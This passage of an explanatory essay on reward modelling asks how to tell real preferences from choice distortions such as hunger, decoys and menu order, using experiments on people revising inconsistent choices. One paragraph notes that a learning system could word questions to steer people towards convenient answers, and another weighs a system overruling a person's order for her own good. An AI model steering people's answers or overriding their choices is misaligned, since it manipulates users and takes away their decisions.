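If she normally eats as soon as she has ordered, her ordinary orders fall only in the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same choice, so the researchers need orders from the middle rows. Hunger belongs in the reward if those orders depend on how hungry she is at the meal, and in the chooser model if they depend on how hungry she is when ordering. In the second case, the table doesn't show which orders to trust, because hunger may tempt her into a burger, or she may fail to foresee, while full, how hungry she will be. To find out, the researchers could serve her the other lunch on randomly chosen days and record how much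 of it she eats.

A similar experiment would help decide whether to include length. Researchers would write a long and a short version of each answer with the same content and let people choose between them. Regardless of their choice, each person would then be randomly given one version to use for a task with a checkable result, such as repairing a program. If people prefer the long version and also do better with it, length belongs in the reward for tasks like that one. If they prefer it but take longer and make as many mistakes, their choice looks like a distortion. This assumes that people want only a quick, correct result from the answer, which is reasonable for repairing a program but not for reading a bedtime story.

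## Letting people's own judgements decide which features count

Choices alone can't supply the normative assumption that a reward model needs, but people's judgements about their own choices might. A reader can say whether she wants a long bedtime story, even though no test can score the story as it could a repaired program. Hunger belongs in the reward if the woman says it is a good reason to order a burger, and in the chooser model if she says it makes her order things she doesn't really want. An engineer still has to assume that what she says is related to what she wants, but that is much less to assume than a complete theory of her mistakes.

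### Asking which features matter

A comparison between two options shows which one a person prefers but not why. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) therefore also ask for the reasons. Their main example is picking mushrooms, where a chef may care about taste and a collector about looks. The person chooses between two mushrooms, says which has the better colour, the better smell and so on, and then describes in her own words which features mattered. Unlike the contextual feature queries about the stove, these questions are about the options' own features.

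The reward is a weighted sum of separate scores for each feature,

R(a) = Σ θⱼ Rⱼ(aⱼ),

where aⱼ is the value of feature j and θⱼ is its weight. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to each answer about a single feature, with that feature's scores Rⱼ(aⱼ) and Rⱼ(bⱼ) in place of the rewards.

Training minimises

(1 − w) × (error on whole mushrooms) + w × (error on single features),

and w = 0.5 worked best.

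Peng and colleagues use the person's own description of a choice to create extra comparisons. People who explain a choice usually mention what mattered to them, so the researchers infer that the features they leave out didn't matter. Suppose mushroom A has a poison level of 0 and a size of 1, and mushroom B has a poison level of 10 and a size of 2. Someone picks A and mentions only the poison. The program swaps the two sizes to make a second comparison and treats her as picking the mushroom without poison again. If she mentions two features out of six, one answer can produce 15 extra comparisons, one for each way of swapping some or all of the other four. The program swaps only the values that appear in that pair, because a feature that made no difference there may matter elsewhere.

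In simulations with perfectly accurate answers, the full method needed fewer comparisons than choices alone to learn an accurate reward, especially when only one of the six features counted. Peng and colleagues plot this saving as learning curves but don't give a single figure for it. The saving doesn't account for the several extra questions that came with each comparison. The method also worked better than choices alone for booking flights, where GPT-4 inferred from people's written descriptions which of eight features they meant.

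Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and split them into three groups of 12. Each group answered a different type of question, and each person saw 30 pairs of mushrooms. The full method again did best. People who compared every feature took longer and were more frustrated than people who only chose between mushrooms. Those who compared every feature and also wrote descriptions were not significantly slower or more frustrated, even though they had the most to do. With 12 people in each group, this may be due to chance.

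The researchers gave these participants rules for scoring mushrooms and taught them to calculate the scores, so the participants weren't reporting their own tastes. The study shows that people can explain a rule they have just learned, but it doesn't show that they know which features drive their own choices.

The swapping also goes wrong when a feature distorts choices without the person noticing. On the menus that list dish A first 80% of the time, the woman picks A in 64% of her orders, though she likes both dishes equally. When asked why, she talks about the food and never mentions the order. The program copies each of her orders with the positions reversed and the same dish chosen. In the enlarged data she picks A 64% of the time whether it comes first or second, so the model gives position no weight and overrates A relative to the other dish by as much as a model that ignores the order.

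Her answer was right, because she doesn't care about the order, but people can be affected by things they don't care about. So an engineer should use her answer to put position in the bias term.

### Showing people their conflicting choices

People can't report an influence they haven't noticed, but they may be able to judge it once they see how it affected their choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions described the same investments in two ways, for example as two gambles in a row or as a single gamble with the combined odds. When a student's answers to two such questions differed, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense for her choices to match or to differ. She could then change one answer, both or neither.

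Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. When their choices conflicted, they revised their original choices 46.0% of the time. Inconsistencies between descriptions fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session, and circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly students, saw six standard rules of rational choice illustrated with diagrams of lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. They then chose between real lotteries that the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between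 a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave both unchanged.

Under one of the rules, a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, if you pick one lottery from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. In an example from the paper, the black lottery gives a 20% chance of $10, the gray one a 40% chance of $6, and the white one a 20% chance of $7. White is a decoy, since it is worse than black. Someone who picks gray over black, but picks black when white is also available, breaks the rule.

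On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule, but those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who did not accept it. The table shows what people did when they saw that they had broken a rule they had accepted. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding and because a few people changed their choices without removing the conflict.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
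|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Don't choose in a circle | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Take the lottery with better odds of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the six rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The first row matters most for reward models because the other options on offer are a contextual feature. In most of these cases, people who saw that a third lottery had changed their choice treated the change as a mistake. Their judgement supports putting decoys in the chooser model.

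People who accept a general rule may still make exceptions to it. Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences* repeats a joke in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. People who find this absurd presumably want to ignore irrelevant alternatives. But some of them would take the second-largest slice of cake so as not to look greedy, and that choice depends on whether a larger slice is there. The post proposes letting people's judgement about the cake overrule the general rule. An engineer should therefore ask people about particular conflicts, as both experiments did, rather than apply a rule everywhere because they once accepted it.

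From the woman's revisions to her lunch orders, an engineer could learn both whether her choices are distorted and when. If she sees both orders and keeps them, hunger belongs in the reward. If she changes the burger she ordered at noon to a salad, the distortion is at noon. If she changes the salad she ordered in the morning to a burger, the distortion is in the morning.

### Correcting an error or pleasing the experimenter

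People may change their answers because they think an experimenter who points out a conflict wants them to. Both teams took precautions against this. Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent, and the returning students revised only 1.9% of those, which shows that they weren't changing answers at random. But students who wanted to please the experimenter by looking sensible would also leave consistent answers alone, so the comparison doesn't rule out that motive.

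Nielsen and Rehbeck took a better precaution by also presenting the opposite of each rule in the same neutral way. One such opposite rule picks C over A for anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 11% of participants accepted these opposite rules, and those whose choices then broke one dropped the rule more often than they changed their choices. People therefore don't accept every rule an experimenter shows them, though the participants may still have guessed which rules an economist would approve of.

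The conflicts that people refused to fix are also evidence that they weren't revising their other choices merely to be polite. Benjamin and colleagues found no decline in violations of one principle, which says roughly that outcomes that might have happened but didn't should not affect a choice. Students who only wanted to please would presumably have complied with this principle too. They may have thought that what might have happened was a good reason for their choice, like Maurice, who minded turning down the mountains to stay at home.

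Later evidence is less encouraging. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. People were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, the ones about irrelevant alternatives and circular choices. There was little data for some of the others. For example, only seven conflicts involved the opposite of the rule that people should repeat their choices. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people tested a harder rule about mixing lotteries, and participants changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as for its opposite. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those who scored above average did both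 about equally often. That could mean some people defer to a rule they don't fully understand.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had broken the rule changed their choices to fit it 21% of the time on average, while those who had broken the opposite rule did so 7% of the time. The difference is statistically significant, but the original figures, by the same measure, were 71% and 17%. In the new experiment, 51% of participants accepted the opposite rule, under which they would get the lottery they had just turned down. Many of them probably misunderstood it or weren't paying attention.

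Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct mistakes they can understand, but that rules about combined gambles are too complicated for them to understand. If so, leaving a conflict alone isn't good evidence of a preference. People may also leave conflicts alone because they are tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

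How people reconsider their choices is therefore decent evidence that they see simple effects of the other options as mistakes, but it can't yet support a general claim that inconsistent choices are errors.

### What a person's own model passes on

Armstrong proposes finding the judgement in how people represent a choice while making it, without asking them about it. He imagines a buyer who watches a film and then says what she would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one film, someone spins a wheel that stops at £0.01 or £100. In the other, someone bites into the bar, showing whether it contains nuts. The buyer offers £1 after seeing £0.01 or a bar without nuts, and £3 after seeing £100 or a bar with nuts. Her prices give no reason to treat the wheel and the nuts differently.

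Armstrong divides the buyer into a modeller and an assessor, which both receive the film and the question. The modeller sends the assessor the facts it treats as relevant. The assessor returns a price, which the modeller announces. The film may have influenced that price in ways the modeller didn't mention. Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that any fact the modeller doesn't pass on isn't relevant to the buyer's reward.

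| Buyer | Film | What the modeller passes on | Prices | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Wheel | the question | £1 or £3 | bias |
| Human-like | Nuts | the question and whether there are nuts | £1 or £3 | preference |
| Reversed | Wheel | the question and the price on the wheel | £1 or £3 | preference |
| Reversed | Nuts | the question | £1 or £3 | bias |

The two buyers always name the same prices but receive opposite verdicts. Armstrong accepts this result. He grants that the reversed buyer cares about the wheel and that nuts distort her judgement, but he wouldn't call her human.

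The model helps explain why it makes sense to ask people which features mattered, because their reports, if accurate, reveal what the modeller passed on. Asking them also avoids the problem with swapping features, since a fact can affect the price without the modeller passing it on.

To apply this test directly, an engineer would have to find the modeller in a human brain. Even then, the test would get some cases wrong. At noon the woman knows she is hungry, so her modeller passes hunger on whether it changes what she wants or only tempts her. Under Armstrong's assumption, every temptation she is aware of would therefore count as a preference. Conversely, someone might avoid a dish because it once made her ill, even though she has forgotten the illness. Her modeller passes nothing on, yet most people would respect her reluctance. The test works best for influences that people neither notice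 nor care about, such as the wheel.

### Regret and self-image

Regret can help with temptations that people do notice. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong discusses the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. He distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting an action, such as not stopping to think. A driver delayed by an accident on a sensible route may regret the delay, but she has no reason to think she chose badly. If the woman often says in the afternoon that she knew the burger was the wrong choice when she ordered it, that is evidence against the noon orders. But regret also depends on context, because it is easier to reject the burger when she is no longer hungry.

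Armstrong also suggests using the stories people tell about themselves. These usually involve a few broad emotions, such as shame or joy, and people tend to dismiss small isolated preferences as quirks. He compares the random number and the rude seller with a third case, in which the seller insults or compliments the buyer on a public broadcast. He calls the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the broadcast perfectly rational, with private rudeness somewhere in between. Most people accept a story about what matters to them that has a place for public humiliation but not for a random number.

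He would therefore train a system to recognise the main emotions and stories before it interprets people's answers. He concedes that people would have to label the emotions, which still means asking them questions, but he expects these categories to make the system more stable. Nobody has shown that they would. People's self-image can also be too flattering. A woman who thinks of herself as a healthy eater may say that none of her burger choices reflect what she really wants, even though she enjoys the burgers.

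### False reasons and leading questions

People lie about their reasons and also get them wrong. *Normative assumptions* points out that training a system on a database of known lies doesn't solve this, because the people who label the lies have their own biases.

One reply is that an engineer doesn't need people to be right about what caused a choice. A shopper may say she chose a wine for its price when she actually took it because it was at eye level. Her explanation is false, but she may still be right that price should count and shelf height shouldn't. Researchers can detect the effect of shelf height by moving the bottles, then ask her only whether shelf height should matter.

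Bernheim and Rangel's objection, that the question is itself a context, is harder to answer. Asking someone whether hunger "made" her order the burger suggests a different answer from asking whether she ordered it "because" she was hungry. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that both main ways of testing whether people regard their inconsistencies as mistakes involve some "education" or "preaching". A system that learns from people's answers could also choose questions that steer them towards convenient answers. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests relying on data the system can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, but admits that the same danger arises when the system asks which influences she would have endorsed.

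Researchers can at least measure how much the presentation of a choice affects people's judgements about it. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes an experiment on whether people's judgements of which choices were mistakes depend on how clearly the display shows how the lotteries' outcomes are related. If a small change in the display reverses those judgements, an engineer shouldn't use them to correct people's choices.

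As Armstrong expects, people and cultures will also disagree about cases like the rude seller. This is a serious obstacle for a chatbot with a single reward model for everyone, because the developer has to decide whose judgement to follow. A reward model for one buyer avoids the problem, since rudeness can count for her and not for her neighbour. But if her own answers change from day to day, her judgement is no more help than her choices were.

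### Overruling a choice for the person's own good

Someone who orders a burger and receives a salad may reasonably object that she didn't ask the system to improve her choices. Her objection is strongest when someone else decided that the choice was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that if a person wants her choices to follow a rule, a policymaker might make her better off by giving her something she wouldn't have chosen. But in half of the conflicts they recorded between rules and choices, people either dropped the rule or left the conflict alone. A system that enforced the rules on everyone would have overruled choices that people had seen and decided to keep.

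If the woman herself has said that her noon orders are mistakes, changing them is closer to following an instruction. But when she is hungry at noon, she may disagree with what she said in the morning, and the system has to choose which judgement to follow.

How sure should it be before overruling her? Replacing the noon burger with a salad gains her 1.39 in reward if noon distorts her choices, and loses her the same amount if she meant the order. Overruling her therefore helps on average if the chance of a mistake is above 50%. Now suppose she dislikes having her order changed, by an amount worth 0.5 whether or not she was mistaken. The chance of a mistake then has to be above

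(1.39 + 0.5) / (2 × 1.39) ≈ 68%.

The more she values making her own choices, the more certain the system has to be that she is wrong before it overrules her. If she values making her own choices at more than 1.39, the system should never overrule her, even when it is sure. It can still remind her of what she said in the morning and let her decide, which has little downside.

### Standards that come with a role

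Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. They say people construct preferences from their values and reasons, sometimes on the spot, and a single reward may not capture even one person's values. When a person's preferences change or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what it would mean for a system to match them. They propose that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate them. They still consider learned rewards useful for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale.

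This could settle what a lunch-ordering system should do without settling what the woman really wants. A waiter can know, without a theory of what customers really want, that he should bring what the customer ordered, mention an ingredient she has said she is allergic to, and not put the expensive dish first to exploit her habit of picking whatever is at the top. A standard for automated ordering could include the same duties and let the woman give instructions in the morning that apply at noon.

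But some standards raise the original question again. A duty not to exploit customers' mistakes requires a view about which choices are mistakes, and a duty to give good advice requires a view about what is good for the person receiving it. The people who negotiate a standard also bring their own judgements about hunger and rudeness, which may depend on how the question is worded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive argument. The best argument for it is that people may agree on how an assistant should behave even when they disagree about which influences on a choice are legitimate. But an assistant that chooses for someone without asking still needs to know something about her preferences.

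### How stable the judgements need to be

Suppose researchers ask the woman twice, a few weeks apart, whether her noon orders are mistakes. If she has a settled view and her errors in reporting it are independent, the rate at which such pairs of answers agree shows how reliable one answer is. With a reliability of a, two answers agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

An agreement rate of 80% implies that each answer is right about 89% of the time. If nothing else favours either view, that is well above the 68% needed to overrule her.

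The errors may not be independent, though. If she always gives the answer she thinks a nutritionist would approve of, her answers will be consistent but may all be wrong. The researchers should therefore vary the conditions that might sway her. They could ask her at random times, before and after meals, and word some questions to hint that consistency is sensible and others to hint that variety is. If her answer stays the same, a reward model can use it. If in the morning she calls her noon orders mistakes, and at noon she calls her morning orders mistakes, her judgements depend on hunger just as her choices do.

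Benjamin and colleagues' second session is a start, but it showed students their conflicts again, so the low final rate of inconsistency partly reflects this reminder. A stricter test would give people new choices months later, without showing them any conflicts. If they had decided that a third option shouldn't matter, decoys should affect them less than they affect people who never took part, or they should at least call the effect a mistake again when they see it.

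In tasks where money determines the reward, researchers could also ask participants which features should count. If participants can't recognise a distortion in these tasks, they probably can't be trusted to recognise one in everyday choices, such as what to eat for lunch.
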